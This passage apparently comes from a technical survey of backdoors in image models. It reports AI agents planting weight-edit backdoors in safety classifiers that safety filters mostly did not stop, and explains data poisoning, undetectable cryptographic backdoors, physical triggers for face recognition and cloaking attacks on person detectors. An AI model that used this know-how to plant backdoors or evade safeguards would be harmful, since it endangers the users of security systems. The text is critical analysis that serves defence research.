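| PaliGemma (reading) | Opus 5.5 | 404,113 (0.014%) | $10 | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL (reading) | Opus 5.5 | 57,447 (0.003%) | $21 | 78–100% |

Each success rate covers three public benchmarks. Performance on clean images changed by no more than two points. The instructions described the job as harmless weight editing, and Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one run, Mythos 5.2 on LlavaGuard.

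The two agents backdoored ShieldGemma 2 in different ways. Opus edited the last layer so that the trigger pushed the verdict directly towards "safe". Mythos edited the part that processes the picture so that, when the trigger was present, the unedited layers received what looked like a blank grey image and correctly called it safe. The lowest figure in the table, 78%, comes from scanned receipts. Qwen2-VL gave the exact target answer on every receipt of ordinary shape but on only 55% of the tall, narrow ones. On the rest it gave a garbled version of "1337", so the correct answer was still lost.

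Users often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, and Dabholkar and colleagues tested whether this removes the backdoor. One edited copy of ShieldGemma 2 kept its backdoor at both compression levels tested. In most other cases, compression disabled the backdoor but also much of the model's normal behaviour. The unedited originals still worked after the same compression, so a user who saw this damage would have reason to be suspicious.

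Weight edits change a few weights by a lot, while honest fine-tuning changes most weights slightly, and this difference can expose the attacker. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an AI agent read-only access to the weights, without the original model or any sample images, and it flagged every edited model and no clean one. The test covered only a handful of models, and the agents that made the edits had been told to preserve accuracy but had not been told to avoid an audit.

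Zeng and colleagues report less perfect results for Lazarus. A detector that an agent built caught 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 on a public platform had such an edit, that detector would raise over 100 false alarms for each edited model it caught. In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes Microsoft's Dimitris Papailiopoulos as saying that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights. A defender needs a trustworthy copy of the original to do this. Pogorelec also reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

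### Changing the architecture

A network's architecture is its wiring: which layers it has, how they connect, and what each one computes. An attacker who designs the architecture can add a branch that looks for the trigger and overrides the answer. In the toy classifier, that means adding a second term to the score:

score = u + v × b + c × b

Here c is a constant written into the network's definition, whereas v is a weight, so retraining on clean data can change u and v but not c. The branch remains even if a user discards all the weights and trains from scratch. Retraining could in principle teach the other layers to cancel out the branch, but only if the training data contained the trigger.

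Reese and colleagues left such backdoors out of the TrojAI tests because they considered them easier to find. Most developers use well-known published architectures, so a buyer can compare the network's definition with the standard one and ask the seller to explain any difference. This defence works less well for a new or heavily customised design, which has no standard version to compare it with. A user who downloads a model and runs the accompanying code may also never make the comparison.

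### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An examiner might catch any of these attacks by inspecting the weights or the code. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could provably prevent this. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient tester, given either an honest model or a backdoored one, can tell which it is noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" excludes methods whose running time grows too quickly with the size of the problem, such as trying every possible input.

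Whether a tester can detect such a backdoor depends on what the tester can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes the two cases that Goldwasser and colleagues define. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. A white-box tester also sees every weight and all the training data.

Their black-box construction uses a digital signature, the technique that lets a computer check that a software update really came from its publisher. The publisher has a secret key that produces signatures and releases a public key that can only check them. The attack goes as follows:

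1. The attacker generates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one.
2. The attacker adds a signature check, using the public key, alongside the original classifier f.
3. The new model treats every input as a message m with a signature s attached. In a photograph, for instance, the visible content could be the message and tiny variations in the pixel values could hold the signature.
4. If s is a valid signature for m, the model gives the attacker's answer t. Otherwise it gives the ordinary answer f(x).

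A black-box tester will see a difference only after submitting an input with a valid signature, and without the secret key, the tester would have to forge that signature. Any efficient test that detected the backdoor would therefore also be an efficient way to forge signatures, so detection is infeasible if forgery is. If a picture has one valid 256-bit signature, a billion random guesses have about a 1 in 10^68 chance of including it. Capturing one triggered photograph helps a defender little, because its signature is not valid for a different picture.

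According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern cryptography depends on that assumption. The more serious limit is that the proof applies only if the tester does not look inside the model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out that the signature check is explicit in the weights, where a white-box examiner could easily find it.

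Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that survive white-box inspection, but only in much simpler models. In one of these constructions, the attacker uses the prescribed training algorithm and the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Another uses a network with a single layer of hidden neurons whose weights are random. In an honest network of this type, each neuron's weights g come from a bell curve with variance 1 in every direction. The attacker picks a secret direction ν, which involves only a few of the input's coordinates, and draws the weights with variance 1 + θ along it. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of ν to the input, giving x + λν. A neuron's response is then

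⟨g, x⟩ + λ⟨g, ν⟩

where the angle brackets multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. The second part varies more from neuron to neuron than it would in an honest network. Because the neurons ignore negative responses and pass on positive ones, the extra spread raises their total, which can push the answer over the threshold.

A tester who knew ν could quickly find the backdoor by measuring the variance along ν. Without ν, the tester has to work out which coordinates matter, and there are about 3 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 secret coordinates out of 1,000. Some methods are faster than checking every set, but researchers conjecture that, for suitable settings, no efficient method can tell the two kinds of network apart. This conjecture is known as the hardness of sparse principal component analysis. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than cryptographers usually demand,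 because the tester's advantage over guessing shrinks slowly as the network grows.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* gives two reasons why the proof does not carry over to the models people use. The proof compares the backdoored weights with a known random distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights in a trained network. It also covers only a single layer, whereas in a deep network the hidden signal has to pass through many. A separate line of work uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but hides how it works. This could in principle hide a backdoor in any network, but the obfuscation remains impractical.

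Several 2026 papers try to close the gap. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* starts from trained image classifiers and adds random noise to the weights to mask the backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* argues that the first paper's proof therefore compares the backdoored model with a noisy version of the original, which no developer would normally produce. The guarantee does not cover an examiner who has the unmodified original. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* aims for a stronger guarantee, that even unlimited computing power would not help a tester detect the backdoor.

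*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* introduces an attack that uses a direction the trained network already has. To tell two classes apart, such as two types of blood cell, a network must represent the difference between them, and the attack amplifies that difference in one layer. The researchers tested it on 16 pairs of classes across two common architectures, ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer, and success rates ranged from 85% to 100%. They call the loss of clean accuracy minimal. It was at most three points for the Vision Transformers, but one ResNet18 model dropped from 93% to 84%. They conjecture that no practical test can find the edit if the examiner has no clean model for comparison.

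None of this conflicts with Kaneko's proof about poisoning, which covers only secrets that a model has to learn from the labels of poisoned examples. In Kaneko's tests with a cryptographically hard secret, the models memorised many of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues put the secret into the model directly or through the random numbers, so the model doesn't have to learn it.

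An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Kaneko cites later work by Goldwasser and other colleagues on defences that remove backdoors without first detecting them.

For now the practical threat from this theory seems limited. The version with the firmest proof can be detected by reading the model's weights, and the versions that would stay hidden either apply to toy networks or rest on assumptions about trained networks that nobody has verified. But the black-box result shows that a company that can only query a supplier's model cannot rule out a backdoor by testing, however many queries it sends.

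### Triggers that nobody planted

The attack on blood-cell classifiers relied on a direction that the network had learned by itself, so an attacker may not have to plant anything. Reese and colleagues looked for "natural trojans" in models that nobody had tampered with. One group of TrojAI testers preferred the term "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies intent.

For both clean and backdoored traffic sign classifiers, the testers computed small patches that made the model consistently misread any sign they were placed on. In the backdoored models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Among the successful patches for signs that had a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger, and most looked similar to it. Excluding these cases, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. No remaining patch of the same size and position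 as the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers nearly always worked. Small patches of random noise almost never worked, so an attacker had to compute the pattern for the model.

Shortcuts learned from the training data are another source of natural vulnerability. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that labels satellite images by type of facility and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. Someone could then disguise a military base by building a pitch there. To look for real cases, the testers trained a classifier on over a million satellite images and checked whether its error rate depended on things that should not matter, such as the time of day. The error rate for military facilities differed sharply between pictures taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and all others (a z-score of −14.3, where anything beyond about ±2 is conventionally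 significant). The testers reported the most extreme result from hundreds of time windows, which exaggerates the score, though chance alone is unlikely to produce one that large. They did not show that anyone could use the pattern to fool the model on demand.

Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, describe an attack that exploits such hidden associations using only queries, without changing the model or its training data. The attacker searches for a mask, a set of changes to colour, brightness and shape, that makes the model's existing outputs correspond to the answers to a different question. They first found a mask that let a handwritten-digit classifier tell the letters A and B apart 96% of the time, outputting "4" for A and "8" for B.

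Their main target was FalconsAI, a filter that labels images as normal or unsafe for work. With the right mask over a photograph of a face, its verdict became a guess about the person in it:

| Hidden task | Accuracy in three runs | Accuracy with the three masks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white | 73%, 84%, 86% | 87% |
| Aged 25 or under, or older | 64–65% | 68% |
| Male or female | 64–66% | 69% |

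Random guessing would score 50%, so the results for age and gender are weak. The ethnicity result is strong enough to show that the filter's output carries information unrelated to its task. An attacker could use somebody else's computers to sort people by ethnicity, and the owner of the filter might get the blame.

The attack is less practical than its description suggests. Finding a mask can take up to 26 million queries, which Cerreta and Costa ran on their own machine in about five hours. A commercial service could charge for that many queries, limit them or notice them. The search also uses maps of which pixels matter most to the model. The standard method for making these maps needs access to the model's internals, and Cerreta and Costa do not explain how an attacker would get them through queries. They also did not test whether a mask could get an unsafe picture past the filter, which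 is what most people attacking such a filter would want.

Cerreta and Costa's method is closer to adversarial reprogramming, an older technique they also discuss, in which an attacker adds a computed pattern to the input to make a model do a different job. They call their method a backdoor attack, but it doesn't meet the definition used here because nobody planted a backdoor. The patches in the TrojAI tests are ordinary adversarial examples.

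*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* argues more broadly that trained networks already contain directions that work as backdoors, so an attacker only has to find them. Its measurements support this in some cases but not in others. The researchers showed the same triggered images to both the clean and the edited models. In one pair of blood-cell classes, the trigger never fooled the clean model but fooled the edited one 89% of the time, so nearly all of the effect came from the edit. In one pair of tissue classes, the trigger already fooled the clean model 96% of the time, and the edit added only four percentage points. The edit added 11 points or fewer in five of the 16 pairs. The attacks on those five pairs were mostly adversarial examples, even though the model had also been edited.

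An examiner who has a clean model can therefore use the comparison to tell an added backdoor from a natural vulnerability. The difference affects what the owner should do, because restoring the developer's original weights removes a backdoor that somebody added later but not a natural vulnerability, which was already in those weights.

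## Physical objects as triggers, and passing a face check

A physical trigger is a real object that activates a backdoor when someone wears or holds it in front of a camera. An attacker who can edit an image file can place a trigger exactly where it works best, but someone in front of a camera has little control over the pixels that reach the model. The nearly invisible triggers that Dabholkar and colleagues used would probably fail in front of a camera, because ordinary changes in room lighting alter the pixels much more than those triggers do.

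### What a camera does to a trigger

An object of width w at distance d appears about F × w / d pixels wide, where F is the focal length of the lens in pixels. If F is 1,000, a pair of sunglasses 14 cm wide spans 140 pixels at one metre and 35 at four metres. A 5 mm ear stud spans 5 pixels at one metre and about one at four. Turning the head can hide part of the object, lighting changes its colour, movement blurs it and compression removes fine detail. The software may also crop the picture so tightly that it cuts the object out.

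Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, measured several of these effects on a published face classifier with a backdoor. The classifier covered 2,622 people, and its trigger was a square pattern in the photograph. The unaltered square worked on 89% of photographs. Moving the square or covering part of it lowered the success rate most, and shrinking it lowered the rate more than enlarging it did. Compressing the finished photograph changed the success rate by less than one percentage point on average. The attack still worked at least half the time after any change too slight for a person to notice. Eight volunteers then held printed copies of the square up to a webcam. The prints worked about as often as the digital version, although the model's confidence was usually lower.

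Attackers can make a trigger more robust by poisoning the training data with varied photographs of the object. Instead of minimising the loss for one perfect view, the training program then minimises the average over many views φ, such as side views and dim ones:

L_poison = average over φ of loss(f(φ(T(x))), t)

In the toy classifier, b was 1 with the badge and 0 without it, but a camera also produces values in between. Suppose a dim side view of the badge gives b = 0.5. With v = 8, a stranger's score is −4 + 8 × 0.5 = 0, so the model assigns a 50% probability that the stranger is an employee. If the poisoned data include such views, training raises v to about 16, and the probability for the dim side view rises to 98.2%.

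This also makes the backdoor easier to set off by accident. A similar badge with b = 0.3 gives 17% at v = 8 but 69% at v = 16. The trade-off is less strict in real networks, which can learn to recognise the badge better instead of just weighting it more heavily, but attackers who want tolerance without accidental triggers still need cover samples.

### Glasses as a key

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the first substantial test with real objects. The researchers trained a face classifier on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. When they digitally pasted a picture of purple sunglasses onto faces, 57 poisoned images were enough for the attack to succeed about 90% of the time.

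The researchers photographed five friends from five angles in each of two pairs of glasses, red-framed reading glasses and black sunglasses. They tested each person on a model that had not been trained on that person's face. The model's poisoned data consisted of the 20 photographs of the other four people in the same glasses, plus up to 180 digitally edited images, and the attack needed both kinds of image.

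With the sunglasses, two of the five people reached 100% success with 40 poisoned samples, while the other three stayed below 100% even with 200. The reading glasses worked less well, though after 80 poisoned samples every wearer fooled the model from at least one of the five angles. These figures are rough because each person's success rate comes from only five photographs per pair of glasses. They still show that an unmodified pair of glasses can work as a trigger for several people, though better for some than for others.

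### Seven objects on ten faces

For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of 10 volunteers, 2,670 of them with one of seven trigger objects. They retrained the last layers of three existing face models to tell the volunteers apart, with a poisoning rate of 25%. The table gives each object's attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets. Without a backdoor, the models had a clean accuracy of 99–100%.

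| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 98% (94%) |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (93%) |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (92%) |
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 98% (90%) | 96% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 81% (94%) |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% (92%) | 58% (89%) | 85% (63%) |

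The dot stickers lower clean accuracy by 9 or 10 points on two of the three models, which a careful buyer would notice, although Wenger and colleagues call the loss negligible. Their description is fair for the sunglasses.

The earrings failed because of where people wear them, not their size, since tattoos about as small worked well. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face, the success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses down to the neck reduced their success rate from 99% to 81%. Face models rely mostly on the eyes, nose and mouth, and give little weight to the edge of the picture. The earrings' 85% success rate on DenseNet is misleading, because that model also misidentified 37% of ordinary photographs. Wenger and colleagues think the model had linked incidental facial features in the poisoned photographs to the target person.

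Pasquini and Böhme's square worked better when it didn't touch the face, which seems to contradict this. Their result probably has more to do with poor recognition of small faces than with the trigger's position. The faces were small in the photographs where the square didn't touch them, and even the clean model recognised only 54% of these faces, compared with 97–98% of those in the other photographs. The backdoored model assigned 32% of the small faces to the target person without any trigger.

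Blur, compression and noise did little to stop the sunglasses and bandana from triggering the backdoor, even when the distortion was strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs. The bandana worked in 95% of frames from new videos. Wenger and colleagues also trained models on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas, and the real objects activated those backdoors about as well as the digital ones. An attacker may therefore not need to photograph anyone, although Chen and colleagues did need real photographs.

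The required poisoning rate is harder to achieve. In a small data set of 10 people, most objects needed 15–25% of the training data to be poisoned. In a second test, the attacker controlled the photographs of only 10 people out of 75 and poisoned a quarter of those photographs. The sunglasses still worked every time, but the white tape's success rate dropped to 68%.

Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers in 26 other accessories, and more than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. Adding correctly labelled photographs of five other bandanas to the training data greatly reduced these false alarms but did not eliminate them. By contrast, only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever set off the sunglasses backdoor, because three volunteers wore ordinary eyeglasses in their clean photographs, which acted as cover samples. When the researchers removed those three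 people and retrained the models, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time. Eyeglasses in clean photographs probably also explain why other glasses never worked in Chen and colleagues' tests, since a data set of 1,283 people is likely to include many who wear them.

Wenger and colleagues also tried four defences that had worked against digital triggers, leaving out the earrings:

- Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that makes a model give the same answer for every input. It flagged 60% of the models with a dot-sticker backdoor, 30% of those with white tape, 10% of those with sunglasses and none of the others.
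- Activation Clustering looks for training photographs that produce unusual activity inside the model. It found 41–54% of the poisoned photographs, depending on the object, but wrongly flagged 58–74% of the clean ones.
- Spectral Signatures looks for statistical outliers in that activity. It found 41–45% of the poisoned photographs, and retraining without the flagged ones reduced the attack success rate by less than 2%.
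- STRIP blends each incoming photograph with others and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant. It caught 11–41% of the triggered photographs.

The last three fail partly because sunglasses are common in photographs. The model processes them with many of the same neurons as a normal face, and they fade when STRIP blends the photograph with another. But a defender can also use the fact that the trigger is probably an ordinary accessory. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) searched a compromised model for triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The right trigger was among their top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for brute force.

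### Inside a face recognition system

The 2017 and 2020 experiments attacked classifiers that have one output for each known person. A company using such a model would have to retrain it for every new employee. Modern systems avoid this by turning each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it, and comparing embeddings. They typically work in five steps:

1. A detector finds the face in the picture and marks landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth.
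2. An alignment program rotates and scales the face so that the eyes are always in the same place.
3. A liveness check tries to reject printed photographs, screens and other fakes.
4. An embedding model converts the aligned face into a list of, for instance, 512 numbers.
5. The system compares this list with a template, the list it stored when the person enrolled.

For the last step, many systems use the cosine similarity of the two lists a and b:

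similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The system accepts a match if the similarity reaches a threshold δ. In verification, the person claims an identity, for example with a card, and the system compares their face with the one template stored for that identity. In identification, the system searches all stored templates.

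Three of these steps use trained models, and an attacker can plant a backdoor in any of them. Alignment and cosine similarity are fixed formulas with no weights to poison. A backdoored detector can report a face where there is none or put the landmarks in the wrong places. A backdoored liveness check can accept a printed photograph. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes planting such a backdoor by embedding features of a fake face in pictures of live ones, with no visible change. A backdoored embedding model can give everyone who carries the trigger nearly the same list of numbers. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) discusses an attack that uses light make-up as the trigger.

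What an attacker needs from the system depends on its purpose. To get through a door, the attacker must be mistaken for someone with access, so the embedding has to land close to a particular template. To get past a camera that looks for wanted people, it only has to move away from the attacker's own template. This is much easier, and covering the face may achieve it without any backdoor. A person whom the system merely fails to recognise stays outside the door. (Clothing that hides someone from a person detector serves only the second purpose.)

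Impersonation is also harder with an embedding model than with a classifier. With a classifier, the attacker can choose an employee as the target label during training. An embedding model is usually trained on people unknown to the company that installs it, so the trigger may move every face to a region that contains no one's template. The usual solution is for an accomplice inside the company to enrol while wearing the trigger. This places the accomplice's template in that region, so anyone else wearing the trigger matches it.

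### Does the trigger survive every stage?

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested such attacks on whole systems. They combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five embedding models into 20 pipelines and planted a backdoor in one model at a time. They define the survival rate of an attack as

survival rate = detection score × share accepted as live × share of false matches

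In each false match, two different people both carry the trigger, one representing the accomplice and the other the intruder. The table shows results for one pipeline with digitally added triggers.

| Model with the backdoor | Trigger | Detection score | Accepted as live | False matches | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (misplaces landmarks) | Wave pattern over the face | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
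| Detector (reports a false face) | Half-transparent square of random pixels | 99.9% | 58.3% | 99.7% | 58.1% |
| Liveness check | Wave pattern | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check | Pattern computed for the model | 99.1% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Embedding model | Wave pattern | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Embedding model | Small patch in the corner of the face | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |

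A single backdoored model can therefore be enough, but testing that model alone would give a poor idea of the risk. The computed pattern fooled the liveness check every time when that check was tested alone, but almost never in the full pipeline, probably because alignment damaged the pattern. The corner patch worked almost perfectly on the embedding model, but the clean liveness check stopped about 80% of the faces that carried it. The most successful attack, on the detector, made the alignment program tilt every face. The later models had not been trained on faces at such an angle, so they accepted them as live and confused them with one another.

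The trigger itself causes some of the false matches, although Le Roux and colleagues attribute these survival rates to the backdoors. In the rows for the liveness check, a clean embedding model matched 89.6% of pairs of different people when both had the wave pattern over their faces. A backdoored embedding model raised this only to 95.3%. Multiplying the clean models' figures gives 94.2% × 79.4% × 89.6% ≈ 67%, so a pipeline with no backdoor might be fooled nearly as often as the one that scored 71.3%. This estimate is rough because it combines results for live and fake faces. The backdoor clearly matters for the small patch, since a clean embedding model matched only 2.9% of pairs with a similar patch.

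*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* describes a 2024 attack that deliberately exploits this weakness. An insider enrols in an untampered system while wearing a computed pattern, and the attacker never touches the training data. When Le Roux and colleagues reproduced the attack, its survival rate was 23.6%, slightly higher than for their corner-patch backdoor. Since nobody has altered the model, the pattern is an adversarial example. A supervisor who makes people remove accessories before enrolling would probably stop both kinds of attack.

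The team also tested real objects as triggers. Printed squares that the backdoored detector took for faces had a survival rate above 95%. The printed trigger for misplacing landmarks was less reliable, and the landmarks flickered between right and wrong positions.

They then planted a backdoor in an embedding model with a beige sticky note as the trigger. They took 20 photographs of the note in someone's hand from different angles and used them to make the poisoned samples. The backdoor worked 100% of the time on digital images. With 10 real people holding the note in front of a camera, about 70% of pairs from the same day got through the whole pipeline, but only about 20% did when the pairs came from different days and the lighting and other conditions had changed. An accomplice would normally enrol well before the break-in, so 20% is the more realistic figure. The attack also failed if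 the person's hand covered two sides of the note or if somebody had drawn a large circle on it.

Planting such a backdoor requires little poisoned data. In Le Roux and colleagues' tests on one embedding model, the corner patch worked at least 99% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, but no more than 4.2% of the time at 0.01%. They suggest that at the lower rate many training batches contain no poisoned image, so the model forgets the trigger between poisoned batches. They varied the rate on only one data set, so it is unclear from this result whether the share or the number of poisoned images matters. Their proposed defence relies on models quickly learning the poisoned identity. Removing the 10 identities that a model learned fastest early in training eliminated the backdoor in all five embedding models.

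### Master keys

A master key backdoor would remove the need for an accomplice, because it lets one person match everyone enrolled. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) demonstrates one whose trigger is the attacker's own face. The face verification system passes two photographs through the same network, takes the differences between the two lists of features, and feeds these into further layers that estimate the probability that both show the same person. In 1–3% of the training pairs, the attacker, who controls the training, replaces one photograph with a picture of their own face and labels the pair "same person".

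The three researchers took turns as the attacker and tried to impersonate 5,749 people whom the model had not seen in training. With a clean model, the researchers' faces matched up to 1.8% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 1%, they matched 56–79% of the time, and at 3%, 85–98%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. The weakest result at each rate came from a photograph taken from the side, because most of the poisoned pictures showed that attacker from the front.

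Guo and colleagues also allowed three attempts, each with a different photograph. At the 1% rate, one attacker succeeded 79%, 56% and 73% of the time with the three photographs. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded against 97.5% of the enrolled people, but the actual figure was 86%. Some people are therefore harder to impersonate whichever photograph the attacker uses. A liveness check gives no protection here because the attacker presents a living face.

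This backdoor sits in the layers that compare the two photographs, which systems based on cosine similarity do not have. In those systems, geometry limits what one master face can match. Suppose the templates of n people point in directions at right angles to each other, which is roughly true of unrelated faces in a good embedding model. If m is the embedding of the master face, scaled to length 1, the squares of its similarities to all n templates add up to at most 1. To match every template it needs a similarity of at least δ with each, so

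n × δ² ≤ 1

With a threshold of 0.5, one face can match at most four such people. An attacker could get around this limit by training the model to place everyone's embeddings closer together, but the model would then also mistake ordinary people for one another.

When Le Roux and colleagues tried to plant master keys in modern embedding models, a master face never matched more than 15.2% of other people, and the highest rates came from the models that had learned ordinary faces least well. Even a low rate could be dangerous in an identification system, because the attacker only has to match one enrolled person. If each comparison had an independent 2% chance of a false match, a search of 200 templates would find at least one 98% of the time. A designer would normally set a stricter threshold for such a search, which would also make the master key less effective.

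### Voices

Speaker verification systems, which check a caller's identity by voice, also compare a new sample with a stored one. In *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020), an attacker who knows nothing about the enrolled speaker poisons the training data so that certain prepared sounds pass as that person. The method divides the training speakers into clusters and gives each cluster its own trigger sound. Using several triggers makes sense given the geometric limit on master faces, since several sounds can cover more of the space of voices than one.

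*MASTERKEY* (2023) tested whether such a trigger still works when played through the air. The researchers played it on a loudspeaker, recorded it with an iPhone 12 at several distances, and tried the recordings on four poisoned models with 310 enrolled speakers from outside the training data. Most success rates were above 80%, and they changed little with distance. The tests covered only short range. The researchers considered long-range attacks on someone's device impractical because the owner would hear the loud sound and intervene. They also tested the attack over a telephone network, where an attacker calling an automated system would not face this problem.

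### Could a piece of jewellery open the door?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) illustrates backdoors with a face recognition system that controls entry to a building and admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Chen and colleagues had described a similar attack on a company's entry system, with glasses as the trigger.

Jewellery makes a poor trigger. Earrings were the only one of Wenger and colleagues' seven objects that failed, and they would probably do even worse in a modern pipeline. Le Roux and colleagues' alignment program puts the eyes at 30% and 70% of the picture's width. Adults' eyes are about 63 mm apart, so the picture is 63 / 0.4 ≈ 158 mm wide. Earrings would be at the very edge, and a necklace would usually be below the bottom of the picture, where it could not affect the embedding model. A necklace could still affect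 a backdoored detector, which processes the whole scene, but none of these experiments tested that.

A large ornament on the nose or forehead is more plausible, since Wenger and colleagues' earrings worked 99% of the time once the researchers moved them to the middle of the face. Size matters because the embedding models' input is only 112 pixels wide. A 5 mm stud would span about 3.5 of those pixels, whereas Le Roux and colleagues' corner patch was 15 pixels wide.

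The attack's success depends as much on the kind of system as on the object. If the door uses a classifier trained on its own employees, as in the 2017 and 2020 experiments, an attacker who can poison the training data can choose an employee to impersonate and would reliably get in by wearing sunglasses. If the door uses embeddings, the attacker would normally also need an accomplice to enrol while wearing the ornament. The closest physical test, with the sticky note, suggests that the intruder would then get in about one time in five on a later day. Trying again immediately might not help much, because the light would be the same. A guard or badge reader at the door could also stop someone the camera had accepted.

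## Making a person disappear from a person detector

Many surveillance systems start with a simpler task than identifying faces. An object detector draws a box around each person in the frame, and the system counts the boxes, follows them, or raises an alarm if one appears where nobody should be. A cloaking backdoor makes the detector leave out the box around anyone who carries the trigger. The attacker doesn't have to match anyone's face template, so the attack needs no accomplice.

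### From a frame to a list of boxes

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how this works in YOLOv2, a detector from the popular YOLO ("you only look once") series. The network reduces the picture to a grid with a resolution 32 times lower, so a picture of 416 by 416 pixels becomes 13 by 13 cells. Each cell produces five candidate boxes of different proportions, for a total of 845. For every candidate, the network outputs a position, a size, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a score for each class, such as "person" or "bicycle".

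Ordinary code then discards the candidates with low scores. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same person, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest score and deletes any others that overlap it heavily. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one of them

It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch.

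In 2022, Ma and colleagues argued that hiding an object is harder than getting a detector to mislabel it, because many candidate boxes cover the same object and the attack has to suppress them all. Suppose 20 boxes cover a person and each has a 1% chance of surviving. If those chances were independent, at least one box would survive 18% of the time (1 − 0.99^20). The scores tend to rise and fall together because they come from the same part of the picture, which helps the attacker.

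YOLO is a one-stage detector, so it produces both the boxes and the classes in a single pass. CenterNet also has one stage, but it locates objects by key points such as their centres instead of using preset box shapes (anchors). Faster R-CNN has two stages. A region proposal network first sorts many anchors into foreground and background, then a second network classifies the foreground boxes and adjusts their edges. Two-stage detectors have generally been more accurate but slower, so YOLO suits live video better. A newer family uses transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *DETOUR* that the transformer detector DETR relates all parts of the image to one another and outputs a finished set of boxes without anchors or non-maximum suppression.

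### Poisoning by leaving out a box

A detector's training label is a list of boxes, and the attacker poisons it by deleting the box around a person wearing the trigger shirt. Training treats everything outside the listed boxes as background, so the model learns to treat people in that shirt as background.

The loss function of YOLOv5 shows how this happens. Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, write it as

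L = α × L_cls + β × L_conf + γ × L_box

where the three terms measure errors in the class, the objectness score and the position of the box, and α, β and γ set their relative importance. The class and position terms apply only where the annotations list an object. Once the attacker has deleted the box, only L_conf is left, and it pushes the objectness score towards zero. In the toy classifier (score = u + v × b), a clearly visible person might have u = 4, which gives an objectness of 98.2%. Poisoning makes v negative. At v = −8, the same person in the trigger shirt scores −4, or 1.8%, and the code discards the box.

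A deleted box also looks like an ordinary mistake, because an annotator can easily overlook someone in a crowded picture. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) note in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* that a few poisoned images could pass for ordinary noise in the data. An earlier T-shirt attack, *TransCAB* (2022), leaves the annotations correct, so there are no missing boxes to notice. But Ma and colleagues say that resizing each image twice is enough to defeat this attack, and that at low poisoning rates it works only on one-stage detectors.

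### A shop-bought T-shirt in 19 videos

The 2025 paper describes the blue bear shirt experiment more fully. Three volunteers wore the blue shirt and the same design in black and yellow, indoors and outdoors. The researchers cut the footage into images and drew a box around everyone except the person in blue, producing 502 poisoned images. The people in black and yellow kept their boxes and served as cover samples. The rest of the training data came from PASCAL VOC, a public collection with 20 kinds of object.

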